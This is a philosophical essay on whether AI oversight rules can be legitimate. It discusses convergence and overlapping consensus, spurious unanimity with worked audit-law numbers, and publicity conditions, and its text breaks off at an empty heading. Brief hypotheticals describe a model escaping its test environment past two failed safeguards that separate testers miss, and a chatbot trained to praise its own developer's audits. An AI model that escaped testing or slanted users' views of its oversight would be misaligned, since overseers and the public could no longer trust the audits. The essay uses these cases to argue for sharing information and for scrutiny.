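Gaus has each person rank the possible rules on some matter, and also rank the option of having no rule at all. A rule is eligible if everyone places it above having no rule. Suppose there are two proposals for overseeing AI. Under S, the auditor can halt a release. Under R, it only reports to a regulator. N means no auditor. The safety group and the developer might rank them like this:

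- Safety group: S > R > N
- Developer: R > S > N

Both proposals are eligible, although the two parties have different favourites. Gaus does not think philosophy can pick between eligible rules, and he accepts whichever one a society actually settles on. If the developer worries so much about leaks that it ranks R > N > S, only R is eligible. If a second developer ranks N first, neither proposal is eligible.

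The convergence view allows people to accept a rule for very different reasons, but it gives each person a veto. Gaus limits the veto by counting only the ranking of rules a person would reach after a respectable amount of good reasoning, so a developer can't block a rule because of a mistake that an afternoon's thought would correct. One could also argue that a company has no veto, since Gaus was writing about what we owe to persons and may not have had in mind objections like a company's wish to avoid an audit.

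The two schools also differ in how much they require people to understand. If the reasons have to be shared, the developer and the safety group must both grasp at least one reason for the audit that each can put to the other. They might agree that nobody should have to take a company's word about a dangerous product, which both can easily understand without knowing how the tests work. On the convergence view, each party needs only its own reason, and in Gaus's version it need not have found that reason yet, as long as decent reasoning would lead it there. The person who designs the rule then has to do much of the work, because she must find out what everyone's reasons are.

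Still, each party must be able to compare the rule with having no rule, which is hard to do for AI. Someone who doesn't know which faults an auditor would catch can't easily say whether a strict auditor is better than none. Parties may also support the same rule because of contradictory beliefs, which Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. For example, a developer may support an audit because it expects its models to pass, while a safety group supports it because it expects them to fail.

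Quong objects that convergence makes people insincere. If I support a law for one reason and urge you to accept it for another that I think is false, I seem to be managing you rather than reasoning with you. The objection has some force, but it depends on whether I am open about my own reasons. A safety campaigner who tells an insurer, "I'm not in this for your premiums, but the audit data should help you set them", has not deceived anyone.

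### Two applications to AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, took up Rawls's idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He asks which values AI systems should follow, given that people around the world disagree about morality. Even if someone found the true moral theory and built it into a machine, he argues, many people would reasonably object to having it imposed on them. He therefore looks for principles that people could endorse from different starting points. One possibility is a global overlapping consensus on human rights, which writers have defended from within African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions. (He also considers principles that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society, and methods that combine everyone's views by voting.)

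The UNESCO survey is mixed evidence for this proposal. Its respondents included the philosopher Lo Chung-Shu, who wrote about a Confucian approach to human rights, but also Benedetto Croce, who thought that criticism had destroyed the theory of natural rights. One defender of human rights within a tradition does not show that the whole tradition accepts them. Human rights also don't settle most questions about how a machine should behave. They give it a reason not to help a torturer, but little guidance on how frankly to answer a frightened patient.

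Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, use Sunstein's idea for the more practical purpose of uniting two loose camps of AI policy researchers. One camp is concerned with present problems such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other with what much more capable systems might do later. Stix and Maas feared that if the camps quarrelled in public, policymakers would treat them as rival interest groups, and that the chance to shape policy would pass as views hardened. They also suspected that people had exaggerated the differences between the camps.

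Stix and Maas set two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement. The underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody expects to resolve it soon or because there isn't time to argue it through, and both sides must want to address an urgent practical problem. They suggest four areas where these conditions might hold. Both camps could support norms of caution about publishing AI research, the first because criminals might misuse a language model now, and the second because of the long-term danger of developing advanced AI in the open. Both could also support limits on military AI, measures against machine-made disinformation, and restrictions on opaque systems that shape what people see and believe. On opaque systems, researchers in the first camp worry about companies that profit from surveillance, while those in the second worry that one generation could fix its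 values in place for all later ones.

The paper's historical evidence is weaker than its argument. Stix and Maas cite the scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. But by the paper's own account, those scientists developed and spread a new understanding of nuclear deterrence, so they shared a theory as well as a policy. The case shows that a united group of experts can influence governments, but not whether they can do so while disagreeing about why their policy is right.

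They acknowledge that an agreement that skips the underlying dispute may be brittle, because nobody knows where its limits lie or which future question will break it. It is a stopgap, and it may cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to a better policy. They also concede that others could contest their claims that AI policy is urgent and the disagreement intractable. Finally, they worry about vagueness, and want agreement on something as definite as a "certification scheme for AI products with safety tests X, Y, Z". If the camps agree only that developers should be responsible, they lose the chance to argue about principles and still have no policy. This standard is stricter than Sunstein's, since he sees a use for abstract agreements, at least in writing constitutions. The Accord's promise that AI will be "operating as intended" would be too vague to meet it, but the companies'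 deadline for hiring an auditor might be definite enough.

The camps' record since 2021 is mixed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a well-known paper on the harms of language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written that paper, replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but rejected its talk of powerful digital minds, which they thought drew attention away from the harm companies were already doing. The two sides opposed each other despite this shared ground, in part because the letter set out its theory of the danger in its opening paragraphs.

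A broader coalition did better in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Child-safety campaigners, musicians, state attorneys general and groups worried about catastrophic risk all opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. They only had to agree on blocking the ban, which is easier than agreeing on how states should regulate AI. Legislators have also found a way to satisfy both camps without much agreement between them. The EU's AI Act bans practices such as social scoring and separately imposes duties on the makers of the most capable models, so each camp can support the law for the part it cares about. None of these efforts tried to carry out Stix and Maas's proposal, so they are at best indirect evidence about it.

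### A case the rule does not settle

Suppose the developer and the safety group get their auditor, and the law requires an audit before each release. A year later, the developer trains a model it doesn't plan to sell. Its own staff use the model to write code and design the next system. Has the developer released the model?

The developer says the law doesn't apply to this model, because it wanted audits so that customers could trust its products, and this model has no customers. The safety group says the law does apply, or at least should, because a model that can act on a company's internal network could do serious damage before any customer sees it. Both read the word in good faith. The law doesn't state what audits are for, because the two sides would not have agreed on it, but whether the law covers this model now depends on that purpose.

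Legal philosophers have long argued about this. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the rule plainly covers cars, but its words don't settle whether it covers roller skates. Lon Fuller replied that even the plain cases depend on the rule's purpose. A working army truck displayed as a war memorial is certainly a vehicle, but if the ban exists to keep the park quiet, it gives no reason to exclude the truck. Dworkin later made a similar point against Sunstein in *In Praise of Theory* (1997). He agreed that judges can settle most cases without much philosophy. But a judge can't know in advance which cases those will be, and when someone challenges the principle she relies on, she has to defend it with a more general one.

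Sunstein's defenders can answer that the parties don't need to foresee every case if they agree on who will decide. The law could send disputes about its meaning to a review panel, which would hear both sides and rule on the narrowest ground it could. The developer and the safety group would then have to accept the panel's authority, but they wouldn't have to share its philosophy. Gaus argued similarly in *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996) that people whose disagreements can't be settled conclusively have reason to accept an umpire, within limits.

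People can agree on human rights rules and act on them without agreeing on where those rights come from, as a Tasmanian case shows. In 1991 Nicholas Toonen, a gay activist, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about a Tasmanian law that made sex between men a crime. The treaty on civil and political rights protects privacy and forbids discrimination on grounds that include sex, but does not mention sexual orientation. In 1994 the committee found that the law violated Toonen's privacy, and added that it took "sex" to include sexual orientation. Australia's parliament passed a law to protect sexual privacy that same year, and Tasmania repealed its ban in 1997.

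But the committee could not enforce its view, and other countries that had ratified the same treaty kept similar laws. Australia had chosen to let individuals complain to the committee, and its federal government was willing to act on the result. A review panel for AI would depend on the same willingness to act on its decisions. Its members would also have to decide what "release" means, and they could hardly do so without some idea of what audits are for. The developer and the safety group would expect this and fight over who was appointed.

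The developer and the safety group would also have to agree on what happens to the model while the panel is deciding. Delay helps the developer if it can keep using the model, and helps the safety group if the developer has to switch it off, so each side can tell which rule it prefers without a theory of legitimacy.

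## Does unanimous support count if it rests on conflicting or mistaken beliefs?

The developer and the safety group from the earlier example both want an independent auditor, the developer because it expects its models to pass and the group because it expects them to fail. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that when people want the same thing for contradictory reasons, their agreement is spurious and gives nobody else a reason to want it. On this view, a legislator would be wrong to conclude that a law requiring the auditor must be good because even these two agree on it.

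### Why a shared preference is not yet a reason

In the paper, Mongin challenges the Pareto principle, one of the foundations of welfare economics. If everyone in a society prefers one option to another, the principle requires anyone who judges on society's behalf to prefer it too. Mongin calls this judge the social observer, who could be an official or someone thinking about what would be right. He thinks the principle, which sounds hard to deny, gets its appeal from three other ideas.

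Appeals to democracy, taste or welfare don't show that a unanimous preference is enough to justify a policy. Democracy gives authority to what citizens decide together, but a decision is different from a preference. Voters can elect a candidate unanimously even though some of them, for tactical reasons, are voting for the person they like least. In matters of taste, nobody is wrong to prefer wine to beer, but my liking for books doesn't entitle libraries to public money, and it wouldn't even if everyone shared it. If a policy really would make everyone better off, that is a strong reason for it, but people often prefer what is bad for them, like a smoker who would rather not stop.

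Without these ideas, the observer knows only that everyone prefers the option. Perhaps they all want a new bridge but haven't considered how it will redirect trade, so she needs to know why they want it.

Mongin then argues that the observer must have a reason for her ranking, and that other people's preferences alone don't give her one. Because she represents these people, she may draw only on their preferences and reasons, so her reason must come from theirs. If their reasons conflict, she needs some way to choose between them, and the Pareto principle doesn't supply one. Each person may be rational and have a perfectly good argument, since the difficulty appears only when the observer puts the arguments together.

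Mongin's example is a small, poor country, L, across a river from a fast-growing one, T. An international organisation will pay for a bridge as soon as the people of L agree to it. Some of them expect the bridge to bring in large numbers of goods, people and techniques from T, which they hope will put an end to L's backward way of life. The others love that way of life. They believe L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient for the poor. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin claims that this gives the organisation no reason to build it. If the first group is right about the businessmen, the second group will have agreed to a bridge that destroys the way of life it loves.

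### How two disagreements cancel out

The same thing can happen with any two people who disagree about both what is likely and what is good. Suppose an event E may or may not happen, and the possible outcomes are c and d. Person 1 thinks E is more likely than not and prefers c. Person 2 thinks E is less likely than not and prefers d. Option a produces c if E happens and d if it doesn't, and option b does the reverse.

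Person 1 expects a to produce c, and person 2 expects it to produce d, so both choose a. In symbols, let P be a person's probability for an event and U the value (or utility) they place on an outcome. A person prefers a to b if

P(E)U(c) + P(not E)U(d) > P(E)U(d) + P(not E)U(c),

which rearranges to

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(d)] > 0.

For person 1 both brackets are positive. For person 2 both are negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive.

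These cases are common. Mongin works with Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, in which one can divide events as finely as one likes. If two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders, then they agree spuriously on infinitely many pairs of options.

### An audit that both sides expect to win

We can illustrate the audit law with invented numbers. An audit ends in a pass or a halt. The developer loses 5 from a halt and gains 2 from a pass, because a pass reassures its customers. The safety group gains 3 from a halt and loses 2 from a pass, because it thinks a pass would probably put a trusted label on a dangerous model. Without the law, both sides get 0.

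| | Pass | Halt | Its estimate of the chance of a pass | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2 | −5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Safety group | −2 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The developer's expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 and the group's is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.0, so both support the law. But if p is the actual chance of a pass, the developer gains on average only if 2p − 5(1 − p) > 0, which requires p > 5/7, or about 0.71. The group gains on average only if 3(1 − p) − 2p > 0, which requires p < 3/5. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so at least one party must be wrong to expect a gain.

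Both could be wrong about p. If it is 0.65, the developer loses 0.45 on average and the group loses 0.25, so they have agreed on a law that makes them both worse off. Whatever the auditor decides about a model, one of them will wish there had been no audit. Some welfare economists, such as Peter Hammond, reject the Pareto principle while people still disagree about the probabilities and accept it once the uncertainty is gone. On their view, the agreement between the developer and the group would give no reason to adopt the law, since neither audit result leaves both better off.

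### The no-betting criterion

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, tried to separate this kind of agreement from the kind that deserves respect by comparing two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob the reverse, so she gives him her banana for his apple. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with $1.33. The equations for the two trades are identical, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, whereas nobody has any reason to change Alice's taste for apples.

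People with different beliefs can make sensible deals. Agnes has an idea for a company and gives it a 90% chance of success, but she won't risk her own million dollars on it. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at only 30%, but the possible profit is so large that he will supply the million in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because they would both still want it if Barry became as optimistic as Agnes.

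Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition to the Pareto principle. Under their "no-betting Pareto" criterion, one option dominates another if everyone affected prefers it given their actual beliefs, and if they would also all prefer it under some single shared belief. Agnes and Barry's deal meets this added condition, unlike Ann and Bill's bet.

The audit law fails as well. If we read the numbers in the table as money, the law is itself a bet. A pass moves 2 from the group to the developer. A halt costs the developer 5 and gives the group only 3. The two have no combined gain in either case.

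Suppose the legislator adds a duty to report serious incidents after release, which places no real burden on the developer. If a dangerous model passes, the group will now hear about the first accidents early and can raise the alarm, so it loses only 0.5 from a pass. It gains on average if 3(1 − p) − 0.5p is positive, so p can be as high as 6/7, or about 0.86. The developer still needs p to be above 5/7. Both can now support the law if they believe p is 0.8, with expected gains of 0.6 for the developer and 0.2 for the group. Neither has changed its forecast. The amendment works because a pass now leaves the two parties better off by a combined 1.5.

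Gilboa and colleagues imagine a financial regulator using the criterion. Two firms that wanted to make a large trade would have to present one set of probabilities under which neither loses. The regulator wouldn't need to know what the firms believe, only how much they value each result. Gilboa and colleagues are cautious about recommending this, but they find the case strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. A legislator also acts for other people, and she could ask the developer and the group to produce one forecast under which both would still support the law. But nobody can prescribe how much a safety group should mind a bad pass, the way a regulator can prescribe a suitable attitude to risk for a pension fund.

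### Is one possible shared belief enough?

Nobody holds the belief, 0.8, that rescues the amended law. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) considers a stricter test, in which each party must also expect the deal to be good for the others. In the paper's version of the bet, Ann and Bill disagree about whether the stock market will rise by more than ten per cent over the next year. Ann asks her father about the bet, and he tells her that if she is right, she is taking advantage of Bill's mistake and should have warned him not to bet.

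The amended audit law fails this test. The group should expect to lose 0.15 under the developer's forecast of 0.9, and the developer should expect to lose 3.6 under the group's forecast of 0.2. To pass the test, the developer would have to lose less than 0.5 from a halt, and the group less than a third from a pass. That requirement seems too strict for two opponents who know each other's forecasts and negotiate in the open. Ann's father would have a stronger point if the developer had withheld test results that would have changed the group's mind.

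The no-betting criterion also depends on how one lists the possible results. The group's loss of 2 from a pass is an average. Suppose it gains 1 when a safe model passes, loses 3 when a dangerous one does, and expects three passes in four to be of dangerous models. That gives 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2. Once we list the two kinds of pass separately, even the original law meets the criterion. If both parties believed that a safe model would pass with 90% probability and a halt would occur with 10%, the developer would expect to gain 1.3 and the group 1.2. So the parties may really disagree about whether the auditor can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, which a table with columns only for pass and halt doesn't show. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that any deal could be made to meet the criterion by adding a far-fetched result in which everyone enjoys eternal bliss. They assume that people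 agree more easily about what could happen than about how likely it is.

A law can also fail the test even if it results from a series of changes that each pass. Gayer and colleagues prove that two no-betting improvements in a row don't always amount to a no-betting improvement overall. The original audit law could have come about this way, for example if the legislature first allowed halts of a few days and later extended them to several months.

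| | Developer, pass | Developer, halt | Group, pass | Group, halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short halts | 1.4 | −0.5 | −1.9 | 1 |
| Change from longer halts | 0.6 | −4.5 | −0.1 | 2 |
| Final law | 2 | −5 | −2 | 3 |

Both parties want each step on their own forecasts. A shared belief of 0.3 would support the first step and one of 0.9 the second, but no belief supports the final law. A legislator who tests only the latest amendment can miss this, so she should also compare the whole law with having no law. (Gayer and colleagues show that a series of steps can't produce a pure bet if each step only redistributes a fixed amount of wealth, but laws usually do more than that.)

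What it means for a forecast about a new kind of model to be wrong depends on what p represents. If p only describes how someone chooses, the developer's 0.9 is no more mistaken than Alice's liking for apples. If science could measure p, the disagreement would disappear once someone did so. Gilboa and colleagues place forecasts between tastes and measurable facts, because people ask experts for forecasts, criticise other people's, and revise their own when they learn something, but treat tastes quite differently. This seems right for audits, since the developer could show the group its test results and reasonably expect the group to revise its forecast. But many people would not commit to a single number for p, and Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the criterion might be too narrow for them.

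### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

Mongin rejects the idea that the observer could fix this by following people whenever they agree on both the probabilities and what they want, because people can share a false belief.

He imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd (one). Suppose both drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers "odd". The observer knows that a person who had drawn black would have said "even", since the other ball was probably black too. She concludes that both drew white, so the total is two and the answer they agreed on is wrong.

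Something similar could happen in an audit. Suppose a model can escape its test environment only if two separate safeguards both fail. One tester finds that the first safeguard doesn't work, and another finds that the second doesn't. Because such faults are rare, each tester assumes the other safeguard works and reports that the model is unlikely to escape. The regulator is worse off than the observer with the urn, because the testers would have given the same verdict if they had found no fault. She can discover the danger only by asking what each tester found.

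Sharing the information solves the problem in both cases. If the two people with the urn hear each other's answers, each can work out that the other drew white, and both change their minds. Mongin suspects that in more complicated cases no fixed number of such exchanges is always enough. He connects this with Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities become common knowledge, those revised probabilities must be equal.

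### Combining everyone's beliefs and values

The legislator could try to avoid these problems by forming her own view that takes everyone's into account. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed how to do this when the probabilities are known, as they are for a fair die. If the legislator is rational in the same sense as the individuals and follows all their unanimous preferences, she must value each outcome at a weighted sum of the values they give it.

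This no longer holds when people have their own probabilities. In their obituary, *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, Baccelli and Pivato (2020) call Mongin's 1995 theorem on this problem his most celebrated result in the field. Roughly stated, the theorem supposes that individuals disagree enough about both probabilities and values. An observer who is rational by their standard and respects every unanimous strict preference must then adopt one person's probabilities, or one person's values, and ignore everyone else's. If she must also respect preferences when some people are indifferent, she can't meet all these conditions.

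The conflict arises with the audit law if a legislator gives equal weight to both parties' forecasts and to their gains and losses. Averaging the forecasts puts the chance of a pass at 0.55. A pass is worth 0 and a halt −2, so the law has an expected value of −0.9, and she opposes it even though both parties want it. At that forecast, she would have to count the group's gains and losses more than 4.6 times as heavily as the developer's before she could support the law.

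According to Mongin, most writers respond by keeping the demand for rationality and giving up the Pareto principle. Others restrict the principle. In 2004 Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler applied it only to choices for which everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The observer can then use a weighted sum of people's values and a weighted average of their beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that this doesn't protect the observer against cases like the urn, which they call complementary ignorance. They also think that deciding what to believe and deciding how much each person's interests count are separate problems, and see no reason to expect one theorem to solve both. It is sensible to separate these problems in the audit too. How much weight the developer's losses deserve is a moral question. To estimate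 how often its models will pass, the legislator should look at test results, which are better evidence than an average of a hopeful company's estimate and a fearful campaign group's.

The problem of conflicting beliefs can remain even when everyone admits to the same uncertainty. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the chance of some event lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would expect to gain from the reform if the probability were 0.8, and Bob would if it were 0.2. But the reform would leave them 40 worse off in total whether or not the event happens.

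### When only the values differ

In these examples people disagree about what will happen, but Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when they agree. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone in L knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want to be rid of the old ways and would rather the poor stayed poor, because comfortable people demand a say in politics. The sentimentalists want to help the poor and will be sorry to lose the old ways. Both groups think the good effect outweighs the bad one, so both want the bridge. Mongin denies that this gives the observer a reason to support it, because the groups disagree about which effect is good and which is bad.

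If he is right, many of the agreements in the previous section are spurious too, since their parties accepted the same rules to serve different values. But the argument seems much weaker here than in the first story. Each group in L knows what it will get and what it must give up, as in any compromise, and Gilboa and colleagues accept agreements that depend only on different tastes. Helping the cynics is somewhat unpleasant because their aim is unpleasant, but that aim would be just as unpleasant if everyone shared it.

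Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, offers a better way to decide when unanimity matters. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. He does only if he had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these three conditions, so all three would deny damages. Yet each condition has the support of the other two judges. If the court votes on the conditions separately, it must award damages that none of its members would award.

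Nehring argues that the judges' unanimous conclusion has little force, because they share a responsibility to decide the case for good reasons. Unanimity has much more force when people share an interest of their own in the result. On this view, the developer and the safety group may accept a gamble over their own affairs, but the legislator who votes on the law needs a better reason than the support of two lobbies, because she is responsible to patients and others who will use the models.

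### What the spurious support leaves standing

A legislator who finds that the parties' reasons for supporting the audit law conflict can no longer count their agreement in its favour, but she can still vote for it on other grounds. Spurious unanimity is not an argument against the law. Mongin says that it doesn't commit the observer to the opposite view.

Mongin's argument also doesn't show that the legislature lacks the authority to pass the audit law. He separates the Pareto principle from the principle that political decisions should come from the people. Majorities whose members want different things are familiar in democratic history, and he thinks they probably create a problem for democratic sovereignty, though not one serious enough to call it into question. If legislators pass the audit law unanimously for contradictory reasons, it is still the law, and the developer must let the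 auditor in. A contract likewise still binds a company that signed it because its forecast was too optimistic.

The law may also be a good one even though its supporters are mistaken, because the table leaves out patients. If p is 0.65, the developer and the group lose 0.7 between them, but the law is still worth having if it saves patients from harm worth 10. Mongin accepts that the observer may end up agreeing with a spuriously unanimous preference. But the observer must then have found one set of reasons convincing, and her argument doesn't rely on the fact that everyone agreed.

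Finally, the parties might talk until their beliefs no longer conflict. Gayer and colleagues point out that debate can change people's beliefs in a way that it can't change their tastes. But if the developer and the safety group agree on a forecast before the vote, at least one of them will stop supporting the original law whatever the forecast is, and at 0.65 both will. With incident reports added, both can keep supporting the law if they agree on a figure between 5/7 and 6/7. Under the original law, a developer with excellent test results has a motive to withhold them until after the vote, because the group would withdraw its support if the results convinced it that the models would pass.

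## Is a regime legitimate if those under it do not understand its justification?

If a developer withholds its test results until after the vote, its plan works only while nobody knows about it. Such a plan fails the test Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the principle on which the person acts) is "incompatible with publicity". The test seems to offer a quick argument against any regime that hides its justification from the people under it. Later philosophers found better reasons for publicity, and most of these require less of ordinary people than one might expect.

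### Plans that depend on secrecy

Kant's example is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour lying between parts of its territory. If it announced this policy, the small states would unite against it and other powers would fight over the neighbour. The policy works only in secret, so Kant concludes that it is unjust. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that a policy that can succeed after being announced may also be unjust. By Kant's own account, a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten rebels with death, because doing so does not weaken him.

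The test also seems to rule out harmless secrets. If police announce the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects will leave beforehand, and if an AI auditor publishes its exact test questions in advance, developers will train their models to answer them. One could defend Kant by testing a more general principle, since the police can announce that they may keep the dates of raids secret without spoiling any raid. But Kant does not say how general the maxim should be, and the developer can likewise announce that companies may keep commercially sensitive test results to themselves, so its plan passes too.

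David Luban suggested a repair, under which the fact that publicity would ruin a plan counts against the plan only if the people who would ruin it have good moral grounds for doing so. The mafia has no such grounds for hiding from the police, but the safety group has good grounds for withdrawing its support, because the test results would show that the law won't do what the group wanted. The repair gives sensible answers in both cases, but only because we have already judged whose grounds are good.

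Luban also imagines courts whose real purpose is to keep the peace, though people accept their rulings because they think the purpose is justice. Similarly, a government could create the AI auditor mainly to keep customers calm while telling everyone that its job is to find dangerous models. Even if the law is public and the auditor holds open hearings, people who endorse the auditor for its stated purpose have accepted a justification that is not the real one. The publicity condition forbids this because it covers a regime's real justification as well as its rules.

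### How much Rawls wanted people to know

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls distinguishes three levels of publicity. At the first level, citizens know the principles of justice, know that others accept them, and can see whether society's main institutions follow them. At the second, they share the general beliefs behind the principles, about human nature and how institutions work, because they can support these beliefs with common sense and uncontroversial science. The third level is the full philosophical justification of the principles. Rawls wants it to be available to everyone but does not require anyone to study it, since many people won't want to take philosophy that far.

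Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a whole society, but we can apply his levels to the audit law. Any adult could learn its rules in a few minutes. The rules rest on the beliefs that companies in a race tend to cut corners, that a dangerous model can look harmless in ordinary use, and that good tests find some of the danger. The full justification would include the statistics of the tests and a theory of how much risk one person may impose on another. Rawls would not object if a nurse who uses the hospital's AI model knew the rules and shared the beliefs but never opened the technical annex.

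The second level is harder to meet. The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" show that people who build these systems disagree about how dangerous the systems are, so some of the beliefs behind the law are too controversial for Rawls's purposes. Hardly anyone disputes that a company should not be the only judge of its own product, so it might be better to rely on that belief.

Rawls also wants people to be able to tell whether others generally follow the rules. We can see whether people generally drop litter, for example, without checking on each of them. G. A. Cohen objected that justice often doesn't require this, and he thought good-faith efforts were enough. In the Second World War, Britons expected one another to "do their bit", though nobody could say exactly how much sacrifice that meant. Couples can likewise have a duty to share housework fairly, even if it is hard to know whether a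 husband's backache really excuses him from the washing-up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the reply that good faith is enough when the sacrifice is small compared with the benefit. People who give up a lot have a stronger claim to know what their duty is and whether others are doing theirs. This applies to AI developers, since a company that delays a release for six months because of a vague duty of care may lose its customers to a rival that interprets the duty more loosely.

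### Where the acceptance came from

People can know the rules and accept the official justification because the authorities taught them to. Bernard Williams argued in "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", published posthumously in 2005, that a state owes a justification to each person it coerces. But he thought a person's acceptance does not help justify the state if they accept only because of the coercive power that needs justifying. Suppose priests run a country's only schools and teach the peasants' children that God wants priests to rule. If the children grow up and agree, their agreement is no evidence that priests should rule.

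All beliefs have causes, though, and democratic states also teach children to value voting. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggests asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A woman who learns that the state wanted her to value voting can look at countries without elections and keep her opinion. A peasant who learns that the priests wrote the lesson to protect their own income might well change his. We often have to guess how someone would respond, so the test won't settle every case, but it explains what is wrong with the priests' lessons without implying that education in general is wrong.

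An AI company could influence its users in a similar way. Suppose many people learn about AI policy from a chatbot, and the company that developed it has trained it to describe audits of the company as thorough. Users would then trust the audits partly because of the company being audited. Williams was writing about coercion, and a chatbot does not force anyone to believe it, but we have much the same reason to discount these users' trust in the audits.

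Anthropic takes a similar view of its own model's opinions. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic says it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it shapes that endorsement. It does want to know where Claude disagrees, which makes sense because disagreement is better evidence when training pushes Claude to agree.

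Institutions can also win acceptance without trying to. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) discuss automated systems that help make decisions about bail, loans and job interviews. They point out that people become less willing to question an institution's legitimacy as it becomes part of daily life, and that automation gives an impression of objectivity. They also criticize researchers on these systems for often treating legitimacy as a matter of public belief, because the public can be wrong. Enron and Volkswagen both had good reputations until their misconduct came out.

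Stone and Mittelstadt still think measuring public opinion is useful, because it can put pressure on the powerful, as campaigns against sweatshops did with Nike and Apple. But a survey that found wide trust in the AI auditor would show only that people see it as legitimate. If few of the respondents knew what the auditor did, the survey would provide very little evidence about whether it had the right to halt a release.

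### The case for keeping people in the dark

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by how much happiness they produce, thought that secrecy could make an action right. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he compares celibacy with lying. It would be a disaster if everyone were celibate or if everyone lied. We can safely tell people that celibacy is permissible, because most of them will want to marry anyway. But if we told people that they may lie when they like, their reluctance to lie would fade. An occasional lie may therefore be right only if the liar does not spread the principle behind it. Sidgwick adds that this view of secrecy should itself be kept fairly secret.

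Suppose the AI auditor can thoroughly test only one model in five, but the developers think it tests all of them, so they take care. If the auditor admitted the truth, some developers would cut corners and people would get hurt, so by Sidgwick's reasoning it should stay silent. Luban's version of Kant's test doesn't help the developers, because they have no good grounds for cutting corners, but it does help the hospitals relying on the four models in five that nobody has properly tested, because those hospitals have an excellent reason to want the truth and act on it.

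In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) argues that Sidgwick's conclusion is no reason to reject a moral theory. He distinguishes three publicity conditions that philosophers have imposed. The weakest rules out any theory that could ever require everyone to stop believing it. A stronger one rules out any theory that could require even some people not to believe it. Rawls's, the strongest, requires that everyone be able to accept the theory and acknowledge it to one another in public. Eggleston attacks the weakest condition because if it fails, the other two also fail.

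His first argument is that the condition begs the question. People can't change their beliefs at will, so a theory can require disbelief only by requiring actions that lead to it, such as changing what schools teach. A utilitarian judges those actions, like all others, by their consequences, so ruling them out in advance assumes that utilitarianism is wrong.

Eggleston also argues that the condition is too demanding, because nearly every moral theory violates it. Suppose you can prevent a disaster only by doing something that will make everyone stop believing your moral theory. If the theory requires people to prevent disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice, it requires you to prevent this one. Even Kant's theory violates the condition, because it forbids lying even when the only alternative is to do something that will make everyone abandon Kantian ethics. A theory satisfies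 the condition only if it puts people's continued belief in it above everything else, including honesty and innocent lives.

Eggleston's cases count against an absolute publicity condition for moral theories, but they give much less support to a secretive regime. He admits that they are unlikely to arise in practice, and a publicity condition for regimes could make an exception for them. A moral theory could also be true even if nobody believed it, as a theorem could. A regime, however, gives people orders and claims the right to do so, and they can reasonably ask what gives it that right.

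Eggleston also considers the republican view of freedom defended by Philip Pettit, on which a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over her, even if they never use it. A small group that deceives everyone else about morality would seem to have this power. Eggleston replies that Pettit doesn't count power as arbitrary if those who hold it are forced to serve the common interests of the people under it, and that secrecy might sometimes serve those interests. But it is hard to see how people could force an auditor to serve their interests if they didn't know what it was doing.

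### Explanations owed to the public

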